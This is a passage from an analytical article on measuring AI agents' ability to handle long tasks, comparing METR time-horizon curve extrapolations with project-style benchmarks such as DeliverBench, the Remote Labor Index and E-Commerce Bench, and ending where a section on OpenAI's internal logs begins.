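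Longer tasks address saturation directly, because they give the curve failures to fit at the top of the range. How much they help depends on how many there are. Suppose a suite gains ten tasks of 100 hours each and a model solves three. With β at 0.6 (roughly the slope implied by Opus 4.6's two horizons), those ten results alone would give a 50% horizon of about 24 hours. Solving four would give about 51 hours, and solving two would give about ten. Including the rest of the suite would make the estimate less sensitive to these results, but a single task could still change it a great deal.

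Estimated task lengths add further uncertainty. For tasks with both a researcher's estimate and timed attempts, METR calculated that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task labelled 100 hours might easily take 50 or 200. If every label were twice the true length, the 24-hour horizon in the example would really be 12 hours.

Even perfect labels wouldn't show that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line with human time. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October, six weeks before the update, that nothing guarantees this beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers. Difficulty might level off again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, and a small improvement in ability would raise horizons sharply. It might also rise more steeply, and horizons would stall while models kept improving. A straight-line fit would hide either change, so they recommend publishing a plot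 of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time alongside the horizons.

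## What a time horizon says about longer projects

The retailer's billing project would take a programmer 160 hours, more than five times as long as any task in TH1.1. Predicting from a time horizon whether a model could do it requires extending the model's curve far past the last data point, so the prediction depends partly on the measurements and partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Three ways to extend the curve

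METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. In the logistic formula, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon equals (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio here is 3.1/16, or about 0.19, which makes β about 0.845. The billing project is ten times as long as the 50% horizon, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^0.845), or about 12.5%.

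A simpler model gives a very different answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work, however much of the task it has already done. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment, for something that hasn't failed yet, its hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. Success halves with each further horizon length:

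p = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks. The billing project is ten times as long as the horizon, so the agent's chance of completing it is 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand, compared with one in eight on the other curve.

Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many steps, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it gets both days right only 25% of the time. The model also fitted METR's original data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough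 given the noise. Mythos Preview's ratio of 0.19 is further from 0.32.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k, to the constant-hazard model:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The risk of failure is constant if k is 1, and if k is below 1 the curve looks as though that risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and a k of about 0.37 for people. A Weibull curve through both of Mythos Preview's horizons has a k of about 0.69, and its prediction for the billing project lies between the other two predictions.

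| Task length | Logistic | Weibull | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 34% | 27% |
| 80 hours | 20% | 12% | 3% |
| 160 hours | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

At 30 hours, about the length of the longest task in TH1.1, the logistic and Weibull predictions are less than three percentage points apart, so a suite with only a handful of tasks near that length could not distinguish them. It would be easier with 160-hour projects. If evaluators ran the model once on each of thirty such projects, they should expect about four successes under the logistic curve, one under the Weibull curve and none under constant hazard. But timing people on those thirty projects would cost at least $1.44 million, as calculated earlier.

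Neither the logistic curve nor the Weibull fits the existing data much better than the other. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance. When METR compared how well curves predicted hidden task families, these two did about equally well. METR's suite can't test any of the predictions for 160-hour tasks, because its longest tasks are far shorter.

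The horizon estimate itself, a lower bound of 16 hours, is also uncertain. Over METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, with β kept at 0.845, the logistic curve's predicted chance of success on the billing project ranges from about 8% to 29%. The constant-hazard prediction ranges from almost zero to 13%, and its value at 55 hours is about the same as the logistic prediction at 16 hours.

METR suspects that errors in the estimated task lengths inflate the strongest models' time horizons. The highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than estimated. A rough correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR couldn't rule out that the true effect was close to zero.

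### Whether the risk falls during a task

A k below 1 can appear even if the risk of failure never changes during any task, so it may not reflect how agents work. It could also mean that an agent that gets through the first few hours has understood the problem and is less likely to go wrong afterwards, which would be encouraging for month-long projects.

Suppose half the tasks in a test are hard for an agent, with a half-life of two hours, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours. At eight hours, the agent succeeds on 6% of the hard tasks and 84% of the easy ones, for an average of 45%. At 16 hours, it succeeds on almost none of the hard tasks and 71% of the easy ones, for an average of 36%. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it from 45% to 20%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the remaining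 successes are on easy tasks.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. Mythos Preview's curve is one of these, but it could also come from tasks in which the risk of failure rises as the task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task can be used to check whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In the example, the chance that two separate runs of an eight-hour task both succeed is 36%, the same as the chance that one run of a 16-hour task succeeds. The two chances are always equal if each task has a constant hazard and the mix of hard and easy tasks doesn't change with length. If the risk fell during a task, one long run would succeed at least as often as two short runs both would. Zhao applied this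 test to METR's public data and found no model with a clearly falling risk. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the results suggested a rising risk. In TH1.1 the result depended on which human times were used. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

The test relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't check. The main one is that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer task. If it isn't, an apparently rising risk may just mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than human time suggests. (Zhao is the paper's only author, and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.)

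The 12.5% success rate for a 160-hour project is an average over projects. If repeated runs usually end the same way, as they do on METR's tasks, the model would complete about one project in eight almost every time and the rest almost never. A retailer with a single billing system to replace may therefore gain little from running the model again if the first attempt fails.

### Why agents fail as work gets longer

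To test the effect of length itself, researchers can make one task longer in stages, as Wang, Bai and colleagues did in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, on four kinds of task: browsing websites, typing operating-system commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated pair of robot arms. For the websites and the operating system, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time, then either added necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or joined several short tasks into one.

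Success fell in all four areas as the tasks grew longer. It usually held up for a while and then dropped sharply, rather than falling in proportion to the added work. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If every step had carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length would have lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate only from 93% to about 86%.

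However, the robot tasks gave the models no chance to recover from a mistake. A model had to write out the whole sequence of movements in advance, and the simulator then carried it out. If the gripper missed a cube, the remaining movements went ahead anyway. The steep decline on these tasks was in planning without feedback, which is harder than working as an agent that can see the result of each step.

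Across all four areas, the models succeeded in 1,137 of 3,132 runs, or 36.3%. An AI judge assigned each of the 1,995 failures to one of seven causes. Planning errors, such as doing steps in the wrong order or leaving one out, accounted for about 57% of them.

| Cause of failure | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Information lost because the history outgrew the model's memory | 18.3% | 2.2% |

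Another third of Claude's failures involved the environment, such as not noticing that a command had failed. In one web task, an agent had to find what customers thought of a brush and the cost of two orders. It opened an address that didn't work, saw the error page and tried the same address twice more. In another, an agent correctly read that a cancelled order had cost $365.42, went to a different page and started looking for the price again.

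These examples show agents failing to recover, but because they were chosen from failed runs, they can't show how often agents notice and correct a mistake. The causes of the failures are also uncertain. The judge agreed closely with one human expert on a sample of 40 failures (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). The judge attributed almost no failures to small errors that build up over time. This may be because a bad early plan that spoils everything after it would probably be labeled a planning error. There is also some doubt about which models the breakdown describes, because the caption of the chart comparing them names two older ones, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

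Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and that agents need better ways to check plans and keep track of instructions. Two models from 2025 are weak evidence for a claim about what larger models will do. The combined web tasks also resemble a list of errands more than a project, because finding the price of one order doesn't depend on finding the price of another. They test whether an agent can keep track of several goals for some minutes, which is only one of the many things a month-long project would require.

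Evidence about people suggests that recovering from mistakes could matter a great deal. In METR's original data, people succeeded at about half the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took around 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been about 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the gap is wider than he reports. He suggests that people may be better at going back and fixing earlier mistakes. He also warns that the pattern could come from averaging people of different ability, just as averaging hard and easy tasks flattens a model's curve.

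### What a horizon of several months would mean

A horizon of several months would be hard to interpret even if the curve were measured perfectly. Kwa stresses in the METR note on the limits of time horizons that a horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can work by itself. The difference is small for a two-hour programming task, because a programmer would do such a task alone anyway.

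Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, but most months-long work requires collaboration, so it isn't clear what a three-month version of METR's tasks would look like. Evaluators could reasonably write either solitary programming jobs or team projects, and Kwa expects different choices to produce quite different trends.

Kwa also asks what a three-year horizon would mean for an AI. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR's suite has no tasks with repeated exchanges between a model and a person.

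The amount of feedback could change the result considerably. An agent with a constant hazard and a 40-hour horizon, left alone, would complete the four-week billing project 1/2^4, or about 6%, of the time. Now suppose a manager checks the work every Friday and, if it is wrong, has the agent redo that week's part once. If second attempts are as likely to succeed as first ones, the agent gets each week's work right 75% of the time and completes the project 0.75^4, or about 32%, of the time. This raises its horizon from 40 hours to about 96. Real second attempts often fail in the same way as the first, but a manager who explains what went wrong might help more than a plain retry would.

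METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs, which limits what a long time horizon shows about generality. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that few or none of them seem to require searching the open internet or a large company's internal network for context missing from the instructions. The essay accepts that an AI able to do anything a person could do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy, since few jobs require planning further ahead than that. But a month-long horizon on METR's tasks would be evidence about a month of this tidier kind of work.

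### Different horizons for different skills

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for screen work are 40 to 100 times shorter, which he attributes partly to models' poor perception. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world is only about two minutes.

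These differences matter more in long projects because longer work is more likely to need several skills. Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon for programming and a 24-minute horizon, 40 times shorter, for using a screen, with a constant hazard in both. It should complete an eight-hour programming job 71% of the time. If one of those hours is spent entering settings in an old program that only works with a mouse, the chance drops to 13%. Unless a person does that part, the agent's weakest skill can decide the outcome even when it takes up little of the time. A horizon based almost entirely on software tasks would not reflect this weakness.

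Progress may also be uneven across skills. Second Thoughts compares AI skills to manufactured goods, whose costs fall at different rates as production grows. Wind turbines, for example, have become cheaper more slowly than solar panels. If horizons for negotiating or managing people grow more slowly than those for programming, the gap will widen, and forecasts for software will become less useful for predicting progress in other work.

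### The 50% standard and the trend

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show how reliable a model is, and he sees unreliability as the main weakness of generative AI. He adds that success at 16-hour software tasks doesn't mean a model can do most things people do in 16 hours, and that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years. Kwa partly agrees, writing that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

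Nobody knows how long a task current models can do at that standard. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. For 160-hour projects, three timed attempts at each of 300 tasks would cost $14.4 million at the rate assumed earlier. Extrapolating the 99% horizon from existing results isn't reliable either, because the answer depends on which curve is fitted. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does.

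Kwa's defence is that the slope of the long-run trend, and the date when a straight-line extension of it reaches one month of work (167 hours), matter more than the exact horizon of any one model. The paper put that date at 2030. In its data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If both keep growing at that rate, requiring a higher success rate only delays the date. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, with a doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

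The agreement between the two doubling times is a good answer to the objection that the choice of 50% created the trend. It is less useful for judging whether a system is general today, since a retailer can't use a success rate that systems will only reach in four years. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, defined by two numbers, so they aren't independent measurements. Kwa points out that a model can even lower its 80% horizon by doing better on very long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

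A trend can also end. Marcus compares extending METR's line indefinitely to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and expecting this to continue until college. He suggests that shortages of energy or chips could slow progress, or that methods that work well for code may not carry over to problems whose answers are harder to check. None of this shows when the doubling will stop, and so far the trend has run ahead of Kwa's original date. Going from 16 hours to 167, about a month of work, takes about 3.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 if it doubles every four months and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. It remains unsettled what reaching that number on METR's scale would mean for a real month-long project.

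### A forecast that moves from 2028 to 2050

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, and Kwa thinks one argument for this is good. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that kept doubling at a steady rate would never become infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point.

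A small change in how doublings speed up makes a large difference to the total time. The table shows how long ten doublings would take under three assumptions about the speedup, if the first takes six months.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 39 months |
| the same time | 60 months |
| 10% more time | 96 months |

In the first case the horizon would become infinite after five years, because the times for all later doublings add up to a finite total, but in the other two cases it would never become infinite.

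The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model with a setting called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which controls roughly how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to Kwa, changing this one setting can move the model's forecast for the first automated coder, an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company, from 2028 to 2050. He adds that there is little data for choosing its value.

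The argument for an infinite horizon also depends on which people the AI is compared with. METR bases a task's length on how long it took people who completed it, so an AI that matched the best person for each task would succeed at every length. But the people METR timed had a horizon of about an hour and a half in the original data, though many of their failures probably didn't reflect a limit on what people can do. An AI could therefore match those people without having an infinite horizon, and the forecast would then lose its main reason to expect ever-faster growth.

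## Tests made of whole projects and open-ended assignments

A time horizon can't establish how well AI handles work that lasts for weeks, because the answer depends on how the curve is extrapolated. Some evaluators have therefore given agents whole projects, or assignments with no fixed end, and graded the results. These tests replace some of the extrapolation with observation, but they cost more than tests of short tasks, and each covers only a few kinds of work.

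### Projects with a client

Liu and colleagues built DeliverBench, published in November 2026, from 11 real projects with the help of 13 professionals. Four projects are in finance and two in medicine. The others cover law, auditing, business strategy, interior design and preparing data for testing AI. The researchers divided the projects into 150 subtasks, 6 to 21 per project, and required 111 finished files in all.

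An agent begins with little more than a third of the 661 input files. The rest arrive in 2 to 15 batches per project. Simulated clients and reviewers comment on the agent's submissions at set points. The agent keeps one workspace throughout, and nobody corrects its files between subtasks, so an error stays until the agent finds it.

In the refinancing mentioned earlier, which the researchers call Project Mars, a company that owns digital infrastructure wants a new loan from a group of lenders, and the agent works for the team arranging it. The project has 13 subtasks in four stages, and these parts depend on each other.

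The agent first investigates the company. It works out how much cash is available to repay debt, then checks environmental permits, insurance, the condition of the equipment and the tax position. In the second stage, it turns these findings into a presentation for lenders and a briefing for an investment committee. It then receives a notice of new interest rates and the lenders' comments, and has to revise the loan terms.

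In the third stage, the agent puts those terms into a financial model. It builds two scenarios by editing its workbook from the previous subtask, so an outdated assumption in the workbook carries over to both scenarios. It also prepares the committee's final papers and an invitation to lenders.

In the last stage, the simulated lenders ask questions about the documents the agent has sent them, so two agents can face different questions. The project ends with six files for the signing, including the scenario model and a draft commitment letter. If the agent found an unresolved permit problem in the second subtask, the problem must still appear in the signing papers eleven subtasks later. The agent must also keep track of what each amount refers to. For example, it must not report the group of companies' total borrowing as the balance of a single loan.

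None of the seven systems did well on Project Mars. The best final package scored 41.8 out of 100, and the average was about 32, the lowest of the 11 projects. Most of the problems arose before the final handover, since no system averaged more than 51 on the subtasks.

### Results across the 11 projects

Each system in the table combines a model with the software that gives it tools. The subtask score is the average for work submitted along the way, and the final score is for the finished package.

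| System | Subtask score | Final score | Projects with a final score of 75 or more | Average running time per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 4 of 11 | 10.5 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 4 of 11 | 2.1 hours |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 1 of 11 | 4.9 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 1 of 11 | 7.9 hours |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 0 of 11 | 8.2 hours |
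| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 0 of 11 | 2.6 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 0 of 11 | 2.3 hours |

Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90 on half of its subtasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 36%. The lead in the final score is too small to say which system is better. Claude beat GPT on seven projects and lost on four, and each system has only one result per project. With so few projects, a single bad result can also change a system's average a lot. Kimi K3 scored zero on Project Mars, probably because it triggered one of the conditions that cancel all other points. If it had scored 40 there, its average would have been 63, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

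Liu and colleagues conclude that skill at separate tasks "does not simply compose into delivery". The final score was lower than the subtask score in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project. In the most striking case, a financial investigation of a manufacturing group, Claude averaged 88 on the subtasks but scored 55 on the package.

Their more detailed scores complicate this conclusion, because agents did worst on the individual files. Across the seven systems, average scores ranged from 38 to 66 for individual files, 51 to 73 for agreement between files and 56 to 74 for the package as a whole. If the main problem were fitting the pieces together, agents should have done worst on agreement between files and on the completeness of the package.

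The researchers graded the final versions of the individual files with 1,150 of the 3,828 criteria they had used for the subtasks. Scores could have dropped because agents failed to update files when new information arrived, which is a failure at project work, or because the files in the final package happened to be the harder ones. The averages don't separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would apply the same criteria to the same files after the subtasks and again at the end of the project.

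### How corrections get lost

Individual cases give better evidence that agents lose track of a project. In the financial investigation, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 wrote the correct amount in its list of changes but left the old one in the spending schedule, which was still used in the calculations. In the interior-design project, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded that the client now wanted a chest of drawers instead of a dressing table, but its register of decisions still listed keeping the dressing table as the current plan.

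GPT-5.6 Sol made a more serious error of this kind in an audit of a company's computer controls. It warned in the summary that nobody had verified whether the records under review were complete, but in the detailed worksheet for the same control it still described the sample as complete.

In the audit, all seven systems met the four criteria that directly concerned the reviewer's comments. Only four passed the check that the resulting changes had reached the other documents they affected, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace those changes from file to file. Responding to a comment is a short task, but finding everything the comment affects requires knowing what is in the rest of the project.

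Agents sometimes repair their own work, which matters for the earlier question of whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. In an investigation of suspicious payments, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on its second subtask because it hadn't submitted the workbook matching bank transactions to business records. During the third subtask it noticed the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows of transactions. It finished with a score of 84, the highest of any system on that project. Under a model in which one failed step ruins the whole task, the project would have failed at the second subtask.

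That package scored 100 for agreement between files but only 60 for acceptance as a whole, because it didn't make clear enough who had to approve the report, or in what order, before it could go out. This kind of weakness was typical of the test. The agents usually produced something under every heading, but the recipient often couldn't act on it. Across all systems, the average score was 76 for covering the requested content and 54 for usability.

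### What DeliverBench leaves out

The original projects took weeks to months of calendar time, which includes waiting for clients. Liu and colleagues don't report how many hours of work the projects involved. No professionals attempted the reconstructed versions, so there is no way to know whether 65 points is poor or close to what a competent team would score against thousands of detailed criteria.

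The researchers also did part of the project manager's job by dividing each project into subtasks, writing instructions for each one and deciding when new material would arrive. So an agent never had to work out what to do first or ask for a missing document. The simulated clients answer within fixed roles and facts, so they can't change their minds about what the project is for. DeliverBench is therefore a good test of whether an agent can keep a long piece of work consistent, but a weaker test of open-ended work.

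Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, applied the grading criteria. Experts agreed with 93% of the 478 decisions they checked, but all of these concerned GPT-5.6 Sol's work on three projects. Luna could be less reliable when grading other systems, or more lenient towards Sol because they share a developer, though any such leniency wasn't enough to put Sol in first place.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index leaves the planning to the agent. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, with no subtasks set out, and returns finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

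The freelancers took 28.9 hours on average, but the median was 11.5 hours, or about a day and a half of work. The average price was about $630 and the median $200. These are prices for real jobs, which is useful when a claim of generality concerns paid work. The figures also show that the typical project in the index is much smaller than the ones behind DeliverBench.

Manus, the best agent in the first round, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). That was in October 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the figure is useful mainly as a baseline. It can't be compared with DeliverBench's 65 points, because those include partial credit for packages that a client might send back.

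The freelance projects in the index leave the agent to plan the work, but no new material or client comments arrive partway through. DeliverBench includes both, but it tells the agent what to work on next. An ordinary month-long project would require the agent to plan the work and revise the plan when the client changes something.

### Running a business for a simulated year

Some work, such as running a shop, has no natural end and so no finished product to grade. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work by giving an agent 100,000 yuan and a simulated year of trading on a Chinese online marketplace. The agent can run up to four shops at once, and its main score is the value of its assets at the end of the year.

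The simulation contains 6,886 products and 576 suppliers, modelled on records from Taobao and Tmall, two marketplaces owned by Alibaba. About a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. The agent has to find out what customers want, bargain over prices, buy stock, ship orders, handle returns and keep enough cash for running costs. Promotions, natural disasters and supply problems change demand during the year.

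Simulated time passes when the agent uses a tool. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, writing to suppliers takes 30 and opening a shop takes 60. The working day runs from 08:00 to 18:00, so twenty messages to suppliers use up the day. The clock then jumps to the next morning. The software charges the day's costs, turns the previous day's demand into orders, delivers stock that is due and cancels any order the agent failed to ship within two days. An agent with nothing to do can skip to the next morning.

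A year of trading produces more text than the agent can read at once. When the record reaches 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software deletes about 60,000, starting with the oldest exchanges. The agent can save up to 20 notes that the software never deletes. If it discovers in March that a supplier is dishonest and doesn't save a note, the evidence may be gone by June, and the agent could order there again.

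Fan and colleagues ran 18 models through the year five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with about 1.43 million yuan on average, or 14 times its starting money, but it ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profit was about average. Four models went bankrupt in at least one run.

The total therefore hides large differences in skill, as an average over a task battery does. It also rewards whatever makes money in this market. GPT-5.6 Sol's losses to fraud may have been small compared with what it gained by moving quickly, or it might have earned much more by choosing suppliers carefully. The researchers publish six other measures so that readers can see such weaknesses.

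One of those measures tests whether the agent learns from experience, which is close to what separates a long project from a series of short tasks. A merchant who buys the same item from the same honest supplier many times should learn the lowest price the supplier will accept. Over 8,647 repeat purchases, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a lower price as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview showed the strongest improvement. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes that model, so an independent run would be useful, and the code is public.

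### What simulated time keeps and removes

Simulation keeps the delay between a decision and its result. An agent that spends all its cash on stock for a promotion might not find out for weeks that it can't pay its running costs. Simulation also keeps the effect of one decision on the next, since money lost in February can't be invested in March. Hardly any of METR's tasks have either feature.

The simulation mainly removes waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 got through the year in 432 turns, each of which could include several actions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns. A typical run has between 1,000 and 4,000 actions. If a skilled person needed five minutes for each action, the simulated year would take between 83 and 333 hours, or about two to eight working weeks. That is long enough to count as a project, but much shorter than the 365 days being simulated.

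The clock also doesn't count the time an agent spends thinking. Looking up a price takes simulated minutes, but the agent can reason about the price for as long as its software allows without using up any of the simulated day. A human merchant has to divide the day between planning and serving customers.

Fan and colleagues also gave up some realism to make results reproducible. In an earlier test, Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers of a vending-machine business. A run can go well because a supplier happened to be generous, or because the agent talked it into an absurd deal. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules decide every price and every acceptance, and a language model only puts the decision into words. This makes it much easier to attribute differences in results to the agents themselves. But a real supplier might respond to an argument that no rule covers, and a real marketplace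 might change its rules partway through. The goal is also fixed. Only the assets at the end count, so the agent never has to decide whether a quick profit is worth a worse reputation for its owner.

EdgeBench, a 2026 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, uses long running times instead of a simulated calendar. An agent spends 12 to 72 hours at a stretch in one environment and has to learn from what happens there. These hours measure how long the agent runs, not the length of the task. The long runs let researchers see whether an agent is still improving on the second or third day, which an hour-long test can't show.

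Fan and colleagues place EdgeBench among tests with a definite end, because each task stops once the agent reaches the goal. They argue that such tests grade only the final product and so miss how an agent recovers from failures or uses its history. DeliverBench is a counterexample, because it has a definite end but grades the work at every stage.

### Work that needs judgement

Research has no single total to score, such as the money made in a simulated shop, and much of its value depends on whether someone chose a worthwhile question and a convincing way to answer it. Kinniment and colleagues included this kind of work in METR's November 2026 update, which concerns abilities relevant to speeding up AI research.

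METR's own researchers scored the models' proposals for new AI evaluations and found none of them useful. They are better placed than most graders to judge, because they build evaluations for a living and would be the people to use a good one.

However, a result of zero is hard to interpret without a human comparison. The software maintainers in METR's March study turned down about a third of the human-written changes, and METR's staff might also find few useful ideas in proposals from outside researchers. The other task, scoring philosophical arguments, has a human comparison, and the models did worse than people.

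Reading and scoring an argument presumably takes minutes or hours. If so, the models' weakness at it has little to do with length, and adding longer programming tasks to a test battery wouldn't reveal it. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as welcoming the move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

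In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents did the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results.

This separates two abilities that a single score would mix. A test that checked only whether the code ran and the experiments finished could have given the agents high marks. The original researchers applied a stricter standard, since an experiment can run perfectly and still fail to support its conclusion. They knew the questions well enough to notice such problems, though they may also have preferred answers that resembled their own. With only two case studies, the result can't provide a failure rate and is best treated as an example of how research can fail after the engineering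 succeeds.

### A year's work in eleven days

By contrast, AI agents finished porting Bun in 11 days with one engineer supervising, at almost 49,000 lines a day. Sumner had thought the rewrite would take a small team a year.

The time-horizon curve implies that this should have been almost impossible. Suppose the team had three engineers who each worked 2,000 hours, or 6,000 hours in total. The logistic curve fitted earlier to Claude Mythos Preview gives a task of that length less than a 1% chance of success. The comparison is loose, because the curve describes a model working alone on METR's tasks and the port used a different set-up. It still suggests that human hours were a poor guide to how hard this job was for AI.

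The old code supplied most of what an agent lacks at the start of an ordinary project. An agent that didn't know how Bun should handle a damaged file or an unusual setting could read the Zig version. The code was also already divided into files and functions, so somebody could assign the pieces without first designing the whole program. A team writing a new JavaScript toolkit would have spent much of its year on those decisions and on attempts it later threw away.

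The existing tests could catch mistakes in the translation, because a test that checks what a program does, rather than how its code looks, works equally well after a change of language. An agent could translate a piece, run the tests, see which ones failed and try again as often as necessary, without waiting for a person. The Rust compiler added another check, since it blocks many common memory errors before a program can run. In the earlier four-week example, a manager's weekly checks helped a great deal, and automatic tests can run far more often.

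The tests also gave the project a defined end. People can count how many tests the new version passes and how many remain, which nobody could do for Project Mars or for a new research question. Passing them all doesn't show that the code is easy to maintain or that it handles cases the tests didn't cover. METR's experience with software maintainers is a reason to check both before treating the two versions as equal.

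If the engineer worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, he spent 132 hours supervising the agents, or more than three working weeks. He also knew the old program. The port is strong evidence that one expert with AI agents can now do some projects that used to need a team, but weaker evidence about what the agents could have done alone.

Cotra describes other cases besides Bun, all from early 2026, in which agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game. These jobs would take a person working alone many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected and better than the agents' time horizons would have suggested. She calls the tasks "very well-specified". The C language, for example, has a published standard, and anyone can test a compiler by giving it existing programs.

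This list somewhat favors successes, because people write about a successful port more often than one they abandoned after a week. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. But even a few successes at this length are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents always fail on projects that would take a person more than a day or two. They fit better with the view that agents can keep working for a very long time when they can repeatedly check their work against something external, such as an old program or a set of tests, to find what is still wrong.

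## How test results compare with work inside AI companies

AI companies' internal logs are a less selective record of agents' work than published accounts of projects like the Bun port. The companies' researchers give agents work every day, and the software logs each session, including the failures. Evaluators can use these logs to check whether a task battery is as hard as real work. If agents solve 80% of the battery's three-hour tasks but only 45% of the three-hour assignments in a log, the battery is probably easier than the work it is meant to represent.

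To get a success rate from a log of agent sessions, somebody has to decide which sessions to count, how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded without help. In a hypothetical session, a researcher asks an agent why a program keeps crashing. The agent blames a damaged file, the researcher tells it to look at the memory settings instead, and it then finds the fault. A colleague who knew the program would have needed 20 minutes, and a newcomer three hours. Depending on whose time is used and whether the researcher's hint counts as help, the session could be recorded as a success on a three-hour task or a failure on a 20-minute one.

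### How OpenAI scores its logs

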